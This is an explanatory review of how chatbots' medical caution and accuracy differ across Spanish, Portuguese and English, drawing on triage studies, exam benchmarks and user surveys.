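# Medical caution in chatbots across Spanish, Portuguese and English

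## What is medical caution in a chatbot, and what would make it consistent?

People ask chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini health questions in dozens of languages. These chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), programs that produce text by predicting what comes next. A chatbot's health answers contain information, and most also contain medical caution, which is everything in the answer that limits how far the reader should rely on it or directs the reader to medical care. Both the information and the caution can change with the language of the question.

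Someone whose left calf has been swollen and sore since a long flight two days ago might ask a chatbot whether to worry. In Spanish, the question could be "Tengo la pantorrilla izquierda hinchada y dolorida desde un vuelo largo hace dos días. ¿Debo preocuparme?" and in Brazilian Portuguese, "Minha panturrilha esquerda está inchada e dolorida desde um voo longo há dois dias. Devo me preocupar?" In English, the chatbot might answer that the swelling may come from a clot in a deep vein, that a muscle strain is also possible, and that a doctor should examine the leg today. In Spanish, it might offer the same two explanations just as tentatively, but advise seeing a doctor only if the pain continues. In Portuguese, it might state as fact that tired muscles caused the swelling, and recommend rest. All three answers read well, so someone who sees only one has no reason to suspect a problem. The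 Spanish answer leaves out the urgency, which matters because a clot can break loose, travel to the lungs and kill. The Portuguese answer also leaves out the possible clot, the uncertainty and the advice to see a doctor.

The way developers build a chatbot does not ensure that those three answers agree. In the first stage, pretraining, a developer adjusts the model until it predicts the next word well across an enormous body of text. Most of the model's information about clots comes from this stage, and *Chatbots Struggle to Answer Medical Questions in Widely Spoken Languages* (Scientific American, 2024) points out that most text online is in English. The pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so in a second stage, tuning, the developer trains it on sample answers and then on ratings of which answers people prefer. Tuning shapes much of how the model answers,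 including how readily it sends a reader to a doctor, and habits learned in one language may carry over only partly to another.

### Hedges, disclaimers, referrals and refusals

Caution takes several forms, and a chatbot can use any of them without the others. A hedge marks a statement as uncertain. A disclaimer is a statement that the chatbot is not a clinician or cannot replace one. A referral is advice to see a health professional, with or without a time limit. In a refusal, the chatbot declines to answer the health question itself.

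| | English | Spanish | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | It may be a clot | Puede que sea un coágulo | Pode ser um coágulo |
| Disclaimer | I am not a doctor | No soy médico | Não sou médico |
| Referral, no time limit | See a doctor | Consulte a un médico | Consulte um médico |
| Referral, with a time limit | See a doctor today | Acuda hoy a un médico | Procure um médico hoje |
| Refusal | I can't answer medical questions | No puedo responder preguntas médicas | Não posso responder a perguntas médicas |

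Setting a time limit is part of triage, which means deciding how soon and where a person should get care. Nurses triage patients who arrive at an emergency department, and a chatbot does the same, by design or not, whenever its answer tells someone to get care "today" or "if it gets worse". Under-triage is recommending less urgent care than the case needs, and over-triage is recommending more. A disclaimer such as "I am not a doctor" gives the reader a reason to doubt the answer but doesn't tell them when or where to get care, so an answer with many disclaimers can still fail to send a person with a blood clot to hospital.

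Caution needs to be scored separately from factual accuracy. An answer could correctly explain that most sore, swollen calves are not caused by a clot, and say nothing more. That would be reckless, because the remaining cases are the reason to have the leg examined. Another answer could wrongly blame a skin infection but tell the reader to get the leg looked at today. The reader would then see a doctor who can find the clot. A test that scores only the diagnosis would rank the first answer above the second, while a test that counts only referrals would miss the second answer's mistake.

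### Why more caution is not always better

One reason to have a chatbot refer everyone to a health professional is that a missed referral can be fatal, while a needless one wastes an afternoon. Scientific American called "Check with your health care professional for more information", a reply a model may give at its most conservative settings, safe but perhaps not always helpful.

One problem is that a referral under every answer carries no information. If a chatbot refers 95% of people with dangerous conditions and 95% of people with trivial ones, being referred doesn't change the odds that a person's condition is dangerous. Sensible readers learn to skip the referral, and will probably also skip it when they do need a doctor.

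A needless visit takes time and can also cost money, as it often does in the United States. HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) covers a national survey of people who had recently used AI for health information, in which 27% did not want to pay for a doctor's visit and 14% could not. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, found that 19% of people who used AI for health information gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and 18% gave the lack of a regular provider. These users have already considered the advice to "see your doctor" and cannot easily follow it. Visits can also be costly in public systems. In *Acesso a cuidados de saúde, 2025*, a report on access to care in Portugal, Pita Barros and Santos note that patients of a universal and largely free service still pay for transport, and that some cannot afford to lose a day's wages.

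In Spain, the drawback of sending people to a doctor is largely the wait. The health ministry's *Primera oleada Barómetro Sanitario* (2026), a survey from March 2026, asked people about their last visit to a family doctor. Only 21.8% were seen on the same day or the next. Another 71.2% waited longer because there was no earlier appointment, and their average wait was 10.27 days. During the year, 22.8% of people had trouble consulting their public family doctor, and 51.7% of them went to an emergency service instead. These figures make the Spanish answer about the calf look worse. "See a doctor if the pain continues" could easily mean ten days with an untreated clot. The same advice for a harmless complaint could send one more person to an emergency waiting room.

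A single chatbot can be too cautious in some cases and not cautious enough in others, so both errors need to be tracked together. Public Health Post's *When Health Advice Comes With No Waiting Room* reports a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's chatbot for medical questions, by a team under Ashwin Ramaswamy. Clinicians wrote patient scenarios ranging from colds to life-threatening emergencies, and the team compared the chatbot's advice with the level of care that expert clinicians thought each patient needed. The advice matched in 93% of routine cases and 76.9% of urgent ones. It matched in only 35.2% of non-urgent cases, where the chatbot often suggested unnecessary care, and in 48.4% of emergencies. In the other 51.6% of emergencies, it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. The chatbot did not reliably distinguish levels of urgency at the two ends of the scale, so making it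 more cautious across the board might rescue some of the emergencies but would send even more people with minor complaints to a clinic.

In health economics, Pita Barros and Santos describe two failures of access, unmet need for care and unnecessary care, and warn that a measure against either can easily worsen the other. They also point out that researchers can learn about missed visits only by asking people, because these visits, unlike needless ones, leave no record in the health system. Anyone who judged a chatbot by clinic data alone would therefore see its over-triage but miss most of its under-triage. *O paciente que chega ao consultório com diagnóstico do ChatGPT* (Baumfeld, 2026), a Brazilian newspaper column, describes two kinds of patient, those with an ordinary pain who become convinced they have a rare disease and those who need an examination but put it off.

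The wording of a chatbot's health advice matters more when readers don't go on to see a professional. Texas 2036, a policy group, cites a US poll from February and March 2026 in which 58% of adults who had consulted an AI tool about their health followed up with a doctor or other provider, compared with 42% for mental health. Many of the rest presumably got no other professional-sounding advice after the chatbot's answer.

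### Three meanings of consistency

"Consistent across languages" can mean at least three things, and a chatbot may pass on one and fail on another.

Consistency can mean using the same words in each language. This is easy to check but a poor guide, because languages express doubt differently. In Portuguese, "Deve ser um estiramento" means that it's probably a strain, but the word-for-word English translation, "it must be a strain", sounds close to certain.

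Consistency can mean giving the same recommendation in every language, even if the wording differs. Let *u* be the urgency the case needs and *a* the urgency the answer advises, on a scale where 0 is care at home, 1 is a routine appointment, 2 is an examination within a day and 3 is emergency care now. Under-triage is *a* < *u*, and over-triage is *a* > *u*. If the swollen calf needs *u* = 2, the English answer (*a* = 2) is right, while the Spanish answer (*a* = 1 at best) and the Portuguese answer (*a* = 0) under-triage it. Giving the same recommendation would require *a* to be equal in all three. A chatbot that advised rest at home in all three languages would meet that requirement, but its advice would be dangerous in each of them.

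The third meaning is that caution should match risk equally well in each language, rising and falling with the danger. At every level of *u*, the chatbot should neither under-triage nor over-triage more often in Spanish or Portuguese than in English. Each level should be checked separately because an average over all cases could hide a language in which the chatbot overstates the danger of colds and understates the danger of blood clots. The error rates also need to be low, because a chatbot could treat speakers of all three languages equally while under-triaging half of all emergencies.

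This third meaning is the main standard in what follows. It is harder to apply than the other two because someone has to decide what *u* is for each case before any comparison. Unlike the second meaning, it also allows that two people with the same leg symptoms might rightly get different instructions because they live in different places. Portugal, for instance, runs a campaign that asks people to phone the national triage line, SNS 24, before going to a hospital emergency department. As Pita Barros and Santos explain, the line directs callers to care at home, a primary care appointment or the hospital. "Call SNS 24 now" may be good advice for someone with the calf symptoms in Porto, but the line does not exist in Recife, Brazil.

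### Language and locale

A locale is a language together with a country, such as Brazilian Portuguese or European Portuguese. A chatbot can always tell the language from the question, but it often has to guess the country. In *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) note that someone who types in Spanish could be a patient in Argentina, a Madrid doctor or a community health worker in the Mexican countryside. These people have different clinical norms, beliefs about health and resources. Researchers use language as a stand-in for these differences mainly because more detailed information is so often missing. Some content, such as how a drug works, should be the same in every country. Screening guidelines differ between countries, and how far answers should follow them is disputed.

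A question in Spanish may equally come from Houston, where the nearest clinic works in English and bills in dollars. Huang, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) report in *Designing Beyond Language* that more than 25 million people in the United States, counting speakers of all languages, speak English less than "very well". They interviewed 14 people who help Spanish-speaking patients through the US health system, and chose Spanish partly to narrow the range of backgrounds. The patients still included immigrants from various countries and people born in the United States. Portuguese is spoken in Brazil, Portugal, Angola and Mozambique, so a chatbot that defaults to Brazil, the largest of the four by population, would give a user in Luanda or Maputo the wrong emergency number.

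### How many people ask

According to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), more than 5% of ChatGPT messages worldwide are about healthcare. One in four of ChatGPT's more than 800 million regular users asks about healthcare each week, and more than 40 million do so every day.

Yamamoto (2026) reports in *IA já é fonte de consulta sobre saúde para 22% dos brasileiros* that 22% of Brazilians consult AI about health, to make sense of symptoms or test results, compared with 71% who use Google. Among Brazilians who already use AI, more than half talk to chatbots about their feelings and health, Lobato (2026) reports in *Mais da metade dos brasileiros que usam IA fala de sentimentos*. The banking federation Febraban (2026) surveyed 3,000 Brazilians about AI in general and found that 82% of users trust the answers, while 36% always or almost always check them against another source. If people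 treat health answers similarly, they will often leave a wrongly confident one unchecked.

In Portugal, the *Estudo Nacional de Saúde 2025* surveyed 953 people for Medicare, a Portuguese health-plan company unrelated to the US programme of the same name. About 38% of respondents had used AI for health questions, including 62.6% of those aged 18 to 24.

Surveys in Spain give very different figures for how many people consult AI about their health. In Madrid's 2025 city health survey of 8,820 residents aged 15 and over, 12.0% consulted AI to make decisions about their health (del Moral Luque, Díaz Olalla and Muñoz Carballo, *Inteligencia artificial, alfabetización sanitaria y utilidades en salud*, 2026). The share was 15.4% among university graduates and 0.7% among people with primary schooling or less. A survey by the insurer Línea Directa, *Dos de cada tres personas en España ya acuden a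 la IA* (2025), reports that two in three people in Spain turn to AI about ailments. Part of the gap may come from the questions, since people can look up an ailment without making a decision based on what they find. The Madrid survey deserves more weight because it is large and comes from a public health body, though it covers only one city.

In June 2026, Pew Research Center found in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* that 34% of US adults use chatbots for health, including 39% of Hispanic adults and 29% of White adults. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% use them to help decide whether to see a doctor, which is effectively triage. KFF found that 29% of adults use AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024, and that Hispanic adults also use it more than White adults. But KFF conducted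 only 73 of its 2,480 interviews in Spanish, so its Hispanic figures mostly describe people who answered in English and do not show how many Hispanic adults type their health questions in Spanish.

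## Is health information less accurate in Spanish and Portuguese than in English?

On medical exam questions, the strongest recent models score about as well in Spanish and Portuguese as in English. Some smaller models do much worse, and in a large test on Brazilian case reports, all four models named the right disease less often in Portuguese than in English. There is less evidence on the written answers people read, and it conflicts. The largest gap, between English and Spanish answers about digestive problems, comes from a study of 14 questions whose published figures are not all consistent.

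### Answers to patients' questions

In an early comparison, *Better to Ask in English*, Jin, Chandra and colleagues (2023) machine-translated 2,070 English health questions, each with an answer from a medical source, into Spanish, Chinese and Hindi. They put the questions to GPT-3.5, which then ran the free version of ChatGPT, and to MedAlpaca, a smaller model that was trained on medical text and wrote poorly in languages other than English.

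Their method, XLingEval, has three measures. Correctness is whether the model's answer agrees with the expert answer and covers as much. Consistency is whether the model gives similar answers when asked the same question ten times in one language. It does not measure whether Spanish and English speakers get the same answer. Verifiability is whether the model can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

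GPT-3.5 contradicted the expert answer 29 times in Spanish and 11 times in English. The difference came from questions about medicines, which produced 23 contradictions in Spanish and 5 in English. The other two sets of questions produced 5 and 1 in Spanish, and 3 and 3 in English. Far more often, GPT-3.5's answer was less complete or less appropriate than the expert's, which happened 237 times in Spanish and 119 times in English. GPT-3.5 did much worse in Hindi, with 111 contradictions, so the advice in the paper's title suits Hindi speakers better than Spanish speakers.

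These counts call for some caution because GPT-3.5 graded its own answers. Medical experts checked 103 of its grades in each language and agreed with about 95% of them in Spanish and 94% in English. But they saw GPT-3.5's grade and reasoning before deciding, and it is easier to accept a plausible grade than to reach it independently. Jin and colleagues found no significant difference in consistency between English and Spanish on the one set they report in detail when they kept the randomness of the model's wording at its minimum. With more randomness, the wording varied slightly more between repeats in Spanish than in English, but the topics did not.

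*Lost in Translation?*, by Suvarnakar, Singh and colleagues, reported a much larger gap in March 2026. The researchers based 14 questions about digestive health on popular US searches, had two translators and a reviewer put them into Spanish, and entered each version into a fresh chat with GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model. Twelve bilingual gastroenterologists, each with more than 15 years of experience, scored all 28 answers for accuracy from 1 to 10. Scores above 5, which counted as accurate, made up 73.3% of the English ratings (123 of 168) and 39.9% of the Spanish ones (67 of 168). The specialists also scored reliability, mainly the credibility of any sources the chatbot cited, and 43% of English ratings passed, compared with 25% of Spanish ones.

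The 168 ratings per language cover only 14 answers, each rated 12 times. Twelve ratings are enough to judge an answer's quality well, but they are a poor guide to what GPT-4o would write next time. Still, the average accuracy score was higher in English for all 14 questions. If language made no difference, the chance of one language scoring higher on every question would be about 1 in 8,000, so a few Spanish answers that happened to be poor can't explain the result.

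A shared preference for English among the raters could explain the lower Spanish scores. The researchers didn't tell them the study's hypothesis, but the raters could see which answers were in Spanish. A specialist who reads and writes mostly in English at work may find a Spanish answer less precise even when its content is the same. The raters also judged accuracy against US guidelines, which could penalise an answer that follows practice elsewhere. This probably matters less than it seems, since answers to "When should I get tested for colon cancer?", which clearly depend on national guidelines, scored 9.4 in English and 9.0 in Spanish.

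Some questions also changed in translation. "What is the management of peptic ulcer disease?" became a question about "tratamiento" (treatment), which is narrower than management. "What are the reasons for blood in my stool?" lost the word "my", so a personal question became a general one. In everyday American English, "blood thinners" often includes aspirin, but the Spanish version asked about "anticoagulantes", which strictly doesn't. That question had one of the larger gaps, 5.3 against 2.5. But the question about the symptoms of colon cancer has an exact Spanish equivalent, and its scores still differed, at 7.7 and 4.3.

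The published figures are also inconsistent. The median accuracy score in Spanish was 6, so at least half of the Spanish ratings were above 5, yet the article counts only 39.9% as accurate. The text reports scores of 8.17 in English and 8.1 in Spanish for the question about blood in the stool, but by the order of the question list, those scores belong to the question about preparing for a colonoscopy, and blood in the stool scores 7.5 and 3.2. If the list order is right, the largest gap in the study is on a symptom that can be a sign of cancer. The study by Suvarnakar and colleagues gives good reason to suspect that GPT-4o's answers were worse in Spanish, but its figures are too inconsistent to support a gap of 33 points.

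*Ensuring Accuracy and Equity in Vaccination Information From ChatGPT and CDC* (Joshi, Ha and colleagues, 2024) found no gap between English and Spanish. The researchers took 16 common questions about childhood vaccines from the website of the CDC, the US public health agency, and put each to GPT-4 three times in each language. Two bilingual students scored the 96 answers from 1 (no misinformation) to 3 (high misinformation). The averages were 1.02 in English and 1.01 in Spanish, and no answer scored 3. Some of the Spanish read like translated English, and some answers kept English phrases such as "herd immunity" in quotation marks.

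GPT-4 is older than GPT-4o, so the better Spanish result can't be due to progress between models. The questions were easier in one respect, because the CDC publishes answers to them in both languages and GPT-4 may well have learned from those pages. The scale was also much coarser. An answer with no misinformation would score a perfect 1 even if it left out half of what a patient should know, whereas the gastroenterologists' scale took marks off for missing details. Both results, and the early ones from GPT-3.5, would make sense if Spanish answers rarely contain false statements but leave out more than English ones. That is a guess, but it is worrying because the missing part could be the warning sign or the advice to see a doctor.

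### Telling true claims from false ones

People also ask chatbots whether something they have heard is true. In *How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?*, Garg and Fetzer (2025) tested seven models on 1,975 claims that British and EU regulators allow on food, such as that calcium is needed for normal bones. GPT-4o-mini translated the claims to produce versions in 21 languages. Each model judged each claim as supported or unsupported three times, and the majority verdict counted. Accuracy was at least as high in Portuguese (95% confidence interval 0.973 to 0.982) as in English (0.962 to 0.973), and clearly lower in Persian (0.878 to 0.898).

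Every claim in this set was true, so the test measured only how often the models accepted true claims. A useful fact-checker must also reject false ones, but a program that answered "supported" to everything would score 100% on this test. The models might therefore have scored higher in Portuguese because they know more in that language, or because they agree more readily in it. The test cannot separate these explanations, and the difference is crucial for someone asking about a fake cancer cure, because a model that agrees too readily could say the cure works.

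Garg and Fetzer also gave the models 9,088 true and false public-health claims in English, and error rates rose to between 28% and 44%. These claims came from news sites, government advice and scientific abstracts, so they were harder in other ways too. There was no Portuguese version.

The verifiability measure in XLingEval includes wrong answers. It uses macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model accepts wrong answers or rejects right ones. On the largest of its three sets, which has nine wrong answers for each right one, GPT-3.5 scored 0.85 in both English and Spanish. On a smaller set, it scored 0.73 in English and between 0.62 and 0.67 in the other three languages. The wrong answers in that smaller set were randomly chosen from answers to other questions, so a model can often reject them as off-topic without knowing any medicine.

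### Diagnosis from Brazilian case reports

The most detailed evidence on Portuguese comes from Souza, Melo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond English Benchmarks*. They built a test called ClinicalBR from 2,892 case reports in 28 Brazilian medical journals, each in a Portuguese and an English version. A case report describes a real patient's symptoms, test results, diagnosis and treatment. The researchers hid the relevant parts and set four tasks:

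- name the most likely diagnosis
- list the diagnoses worth considering (a differential diagnosis)
- recommend tests
- plan the treatment, once told the diagnosis

They tested MedGemma-27B, Google's medical model; Sabiá-4, a commercial model built for Brazilian Portuguese; and DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, two models trained to reason step by step before answering. Each cell below gives the Portuguese score, then the English score.

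| | Diagnosis (accuracy) | Differential diagnosis (F1) | Tests (F1) | Treatment (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 0.401 / 0.523 | 0.205 / 0.229 | 0.039 / 0.027 | 0.807 / 0.780 |
| Sabiá-4 | 0.434 / 0.541 | 0.218 / 0.214 | 0.044 / 0.032 | 0.822 / 0.808 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.541 / 0.615 | 0.267 / 0.250 | 0.053 / 0.040 | 0.836 / 0.814 |
| o3-mini | 0.558 / 0.639 | 0.243 / 0.238 | 0.019 / 0.015 | 0.837 / 0.821 |

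F1 measures how closely the model's list matches a reference list. It equals 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of the model's suggestions that are on the reference list and *R* is the share of the reference list that the model suggests.

All four models diagnosed cases more accurately in English than in Portuguese, by 7.5 to 12.1 percentage points over 2,135 cases, and none of the confidence intervals includes zero. Even Sabiá-4, which was built for Portuguese, scored 10.7 points lower in that language. The English advantage mostly disappears on the other three tasks. Only MedGemma's differential diagnoses were clearly better in English, and DeepSeek-R1's were slightly better in Portuguese. The scores for tests and treatment in the table tend to be slightly higher in Portuguese.

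Souza and colleagues conclude that the gap appears when a model has to retrieve a single answer and disappears when the task calls for structured reasoning. This is supported by the results for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which included the right diagnosis among their top five about 45% of the time in either language. Apparently they could produce the right diagnosis in Portuguese but were less likely to give it as their single answer.

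However, the tasks differ in more than the reasoning they require. Diagnosis was scored as right or wrong, while the other tasks gave partial credit. The reference lists for differential diagnosis came from another model that had seen the whole case, not from a doctor. Every model did badly on tests, with no score in the table above 0.053, which leaves little room for a gap to show. A separate analysis in the same article puts English slightly ahead on tests for three of the four models. The diagnosis gap is therefore well supported, but the lack of a gap on the other tasks may be partly because the scoring could not detect one.

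All four models did better on the 219 tropical cases than on the full set, although the researchers had expected diseases common in Brazil to be harder because English medical text covers them less. In Portuguese, o3-mini diagnosed 60.6% of the tropical cases correctly, against 55.8% overall. Dengue and Chagas disease, though tropical, are described in a great deal of English research. A model that recognises dengue may still not know how to treat it under Brazil's national guidelines.

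A case report also differs from a patient's message because it gives the findings in medical language, often with scans and laboratory results. The 8-point gap for o3-mini shows that a fairly capable model can use the same clinical facts less well in Portuguese. It is unknown how much of that gap would remain if a patient wrote "minha panturrilha está inchada" ("my calf is swollen").

### Exam questions in parallel versions

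Multiple-choice exams avoid many grading problems because each question has one correct answer. They also make it easy to compare older and newer models.

*Multi-OphthaLingua* (Restrepo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests language models on eye medicine, using questions that specialists wrote in Portuguese and translated by hand into six other languages. GPT-3.5 scored 46.2% in English, 38.4% in Spanish and 39.0% in Portuguese. The next generation, GPT-4, scored 63.4%, 65.2% and 61.6%, so nearly all of the gap was gone. The paper gives a total of 1,184 questions, but GPT-4's percentages correspond exactly to 104, 107 and 101 correct answers out of 164. This suggests that the test has only about 164 different questions and that the total counts each one roughly once per language. If so, GPT-4 answered three more questions correctly in Spanish than in English, and three fewer in Portuguese.

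Models may do better in Portuguese on questions first written in Portuguese. Matos, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 568 exam questions with images from Brazil, Spain, Israel and Japan for *WorldMedQA-V*, and had clinicians check the English translations. On the Brazilian questions, from an exam for doctors who trained abroad, GPT-4o scored 75% in Portuguese and 67% in English. Translation can remove a hint or add an ambiguity, which would lower English scores here and Spanish or Portuguese scores in tests first written in English. But models generally did better in English on the questions from Spain, so they don't always do better in a question's original language.

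*HealMed*, an August 2026 test by Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), includes the newest models in any of these comparisons. It has 1,000 matching items in each of nine languages, including English, Spanish and Portuguese. Two medical experts reviewed every translation and changed only about 1.0% of the words in Spanish and 2.7% in Portuguese. So few changes are reassuring for the other studies that relied on machine translation. Across 14 models, average accuracy on the fixed-choice tasks was 2.1 to 3.8 points lower in German, Spanish and Portuguese than in English.

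That average hides a split between models. Three of the sets in *HealMed* come from medical exams. One uses Spanish exams for specialist health posts, one uses professional exams from the United States, China and Taiwan, and one comes from *MedExpQA* (2024), which put questions from Spain's entrance exam for medical residents into English, French and Italian. Averaging the published scores on these three sets, 225 questions in all, gives these percentages of correct answers:

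| | English | Spanish | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 95.6 |
| o4-mini | 95.6 | 95.6 | 93.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.2 | 94.7 | 93.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.1 | 93.3 | 93.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.7 | 91.6 | 93.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | 86.7 | 75.1 | 76.0 |
| MediPhi | 66.2 | 54.2 | 54.7 |

With 225 questions, a score near 94% is uncertain by about three points either way, so the first five models show no clear gap. The last two, small models adapted to medicine, lose 11 or 12 points. Medical training evidently did not give them the same knowledge in every language. A clinic that runs a small medical model on its own computers, perhaps to protect patients' privacy, could therefore serve its Spanish speakers worse than a general chatbot would.

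The first five models did lose some accuracy on other tasks. In one *HealMed* task, models judge whether a conclusion follows from a set of research findings. The five averaged 75.5% in English, 72.3% in Spanish and 70.5% in Portuguese. On a set of harder questions with more answer options, they lost five points in Portuguese but almost none in Spanish. Developers have already released successors to these models, so even these results are slightly out of date.

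### Why the results disagree

Differences in model strength explain part of the disagreement. GPT-3.5 and small medical models lose several points or more in Spanish and Portuguese on exams where stronger models lose almost nothing. But a strong model can still do poorly in one of these languages. GPT-4o scored poorly on digestive health in Spanish, though it scored high on the Brazilian exam in Portuguese.

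The task seems to matter at least as much. Exam options include the correct diagnosis, so a model can select it even if it could not reliably produce the disease's name in Portuguese. In ClinicalBR, the model has to produce the name itself. Exam results can therefore be nearly equal despite an 8-point gap in diagnosis. Patients' questions are closer to the ClinicalBR task because they also come without options. The difficulty of the question matters too. Europa Press' *IA en Medicina* (2026) describes a study of more than 2,400 chatbot answers about epidurals, in Spanish and English, in which the more complex or controversial questions got the worst answers. Results on simple vaccine questions may be a poor guide to accuracy on complex or controversial ones.

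Some comparisons don't use the same questions in each language. *Cross-Linguistic Failures and Disparities in LLM Medical Reasoning*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not consistently score highest in English. One of its two tests was XMedBench, which covers six languages but, according to *HealMed*, does not match its questions across them. If the Spanish questions are easier, a model will look better in Spanish.

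Graders can also create a gap between languages or hide one. In ClinicalBR, one of the three language models that graded treatment plans scored the Portuguese plans higher, but the other two did not. When Souza and colleagues pooled the scores from all three, accuracy differed by no more than 0.005 between the languages.

The written answers in *HealMed* have a similar problem, because their scores probably don't mean the same thing in each language. GPT-5.5 scored the answers from 1 to 5, and GPT-5.4's average over the three sets of questions was 4.10 in English, 4.28 in Spanish, 4.42 in Portuguese and 4.23 in Zulu. GPT-5.4 is unlikely to give better medical answers in Zulu than in English, especially as it did worse in Zulu on most of the fixed-choice sets. *HealMed* compared the grader with medical experts in Chinese, Japanese and Thai, but not in Spanish or Portuguese, and agreement ranged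 from good in Thai to very poor in Japanese. The grader does not simply favour every answer outside English, since older models scored lower in Spanish and Portuguese than in English on the same questions. DeepSeek-V3, for example, averaged 4.31 in English, 3.96 in Spanish and 3.99 in Portuguese.

The studies also define a correct answer differently. It can be the right multiple-choice letter, the name of a disease, the absence of false statements, or everything a specialist would want a patient to know. Only the last definition covers caution to much extent, and it combines caution with other things. *HealMed* instructs its grader, GPT-5.5, to lower the completeness score when an answer omits important warnings, uncertainty or advice to seek care that the expert answer contains. An answer that omits advice to see a doctor can therefore get the same score as one that omits a side effect.

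## Do disclaimers, hedges, referrals and refusals vary with the language?

Chatbots almost never refuse a health question in English, Spanish or Portuguese. Refusals are the only one of the four behaviours that researchers have counted directly in all three languages. For disclaimers, hedges and referrals, the direct evidence is limited to one published exchange with GPT-4 in Spanish, with nothing in Portuguese. Comparisons of English with other languages suggest that answers differ more in which warnings and next steps they include than in whether they send people to a doctor.

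### Few disclaimers and many referrals in English

Disclaimers have become rare in English answers. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, collected 500 medical questions that people commonly type into search engines and asked 17 language models each question three times. The share of answers with a disclaimer averaged 26.3% for 2022 models, 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

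The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so part of the fall could reflect changes in which companies' models were averaged each year. But disclaimers also became less common across OpenAI's models, falling from 26.3% of answers for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% for GPT-4, 14.7% for GPT-4 Turbo and zero for GPT-4.5. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash was a large exception in 2024, with disclaimers in 57.2% of answers, but Gemini 2.0 Flash included them in only 2.1%.

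Even when disclaimers were more common, they did not appear most often where the danger was greatest. Across all years, 14.1% of answers about symptoms and treatment had one, compared with 4.8% of answers about emergencies and 2.5% of answers about medicines.

Referrals are a different matter. At the Charité hospital in Berlin, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, found that 97% of 908 chatbot answers told the reader to consult a professional, at least if symptoms continued or got worse. They started from 1,000 real messages that patients had sent to online doctors, and kept the 227 in which someone described undiagnosed symptoms, had not yet seen a doctor about them and attached no images or test results. A doctor and a psychologist rated 77 of these as low urgency (online advice is enough at first), 110 as intermediate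 (an outpatient visit is advisable) and 40 as high (the person needs to be seen soon or urgently). Four models answered all 227 in July 2025, and each answer received a level from 1 to 5:

| Level | Strongest caution in the answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | No disclaimer and no referral |
| 2 | General disclaimer, such as "I am not a doctor" |
| 3 | See a professional if symptoms persist, get worse or change |
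| 4 | See a professional |
| 5 | See a professional urgently |

Each answer is scored only by the highest level it reaches. An answer that opens with "I am not a doctor" and ends with "go to the emergency department" scores 5, and the results don't record its disclaimer.

| | Level 4 or 5 | Level 5 (of 227 answers) | Low urgency but level 5 (of 77) | High urgency but below level 4 (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
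| GPT-4o | 88% | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89% | 87 | 9 | 0 |
| Grok 3 | 89% | 52 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74% | 51 | 2 | 1 |

All four models gave stronger referrals as urgency rose, and only 4 of the 160 answers to high-urgency messages lacked a plain referral. The models differed much more in how often they called for urgent care. GPT-4o did so in 23 answers. Two of those were to low-urgency messages, so at most 21 of its 40 answers to high-urgency messages called for urgent care.

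The models also referred many people who probably didn't need a referral. Of the 908 answers, 135 fell below level 4, and four of those answered high-urgency messages. Even if the other 131 all answered low-urgency messages, 177 of the 308 low-urgency answers, or 57%, still told the person outright to see a professional.

GPT-4o assigned the levels, including those of its own answers. Two doctors checked 240 answers, and GPT-4o agreed with them somewhat less than they agreed with each other. The doctors chose level 3 more often than did the language models the team tried as raters, so some answers counted as plain referrals may have been conditional ones.

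The two findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Sharma and colleagues looked for statements that the model is not a medical professional, and deliberately left out advice to consult a doctor. Grok 3, which appears in both studies, gave no disclaimers in the first but gave plain or urgent referrals in 89% of answers in the second. The questions also differed, since a search query about, for example, a drug interaction gives less reason for a referral than a patient's account of unexplained symptoms.

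The share of answers with a disclaimer can also depend on the task. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a study of low back pain with newer models, found a health disclaimer in 82.8% of answers to text questions but only 28% of answers to questions with images. The gap between that 82.8% and the 0.97% from 2025 is more likely due to different definitions and questions than to a return of disclaimers. Comparing languages therefore requires the same definition, questions and models in each language, and few studies have all three.

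### Direct evidence on Spanish and Portuguese

*ChatGPT's Role in Improving Education Among Patients Seeking Emergency Medical Treatment* (2024) contains the one exchange in Spanish. Halaseh, Yang and colleagues asked the same question in English and then in Spanish. GPT-3.5 gave the same response in both languages. GPT-4 was more cautious in English, while its Spanish answer contained what the article calls "unhedged encouragement for further medical care".

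The Spanish answer was less cautious only in its hedging. Its referral to a professional was plainer, which would be better for someone with a possible clot. GPT-4's wording also varies between attempts, so asking the question twice in English might have produced the same contrast.

*Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Their Responses to Most Searched Spanish Cancer Questions* covers six chatbots. Their Spanish answers were of good quality but scored low on actionability, or how well they help readers see what to do next. The researchers worry that this could affect whether Hispanic patients seek care for cancer symptoms. They compared their results with earlier studies in English instead of asking the same questions in both languages. One of those studies had also found low actionability, so the weakness may have little to do with Spanish.

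The evidence on refusals is much better. *HealMed* counted them in 400 written answers per language from each of four models, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, o4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. No model refused a question in English or Spanish, and the only refusal in Portuguese was by GPT-5.4. GPT-4o's refusals were mostly in languages with much less text online, with six in Swahili and eight in Zulu.

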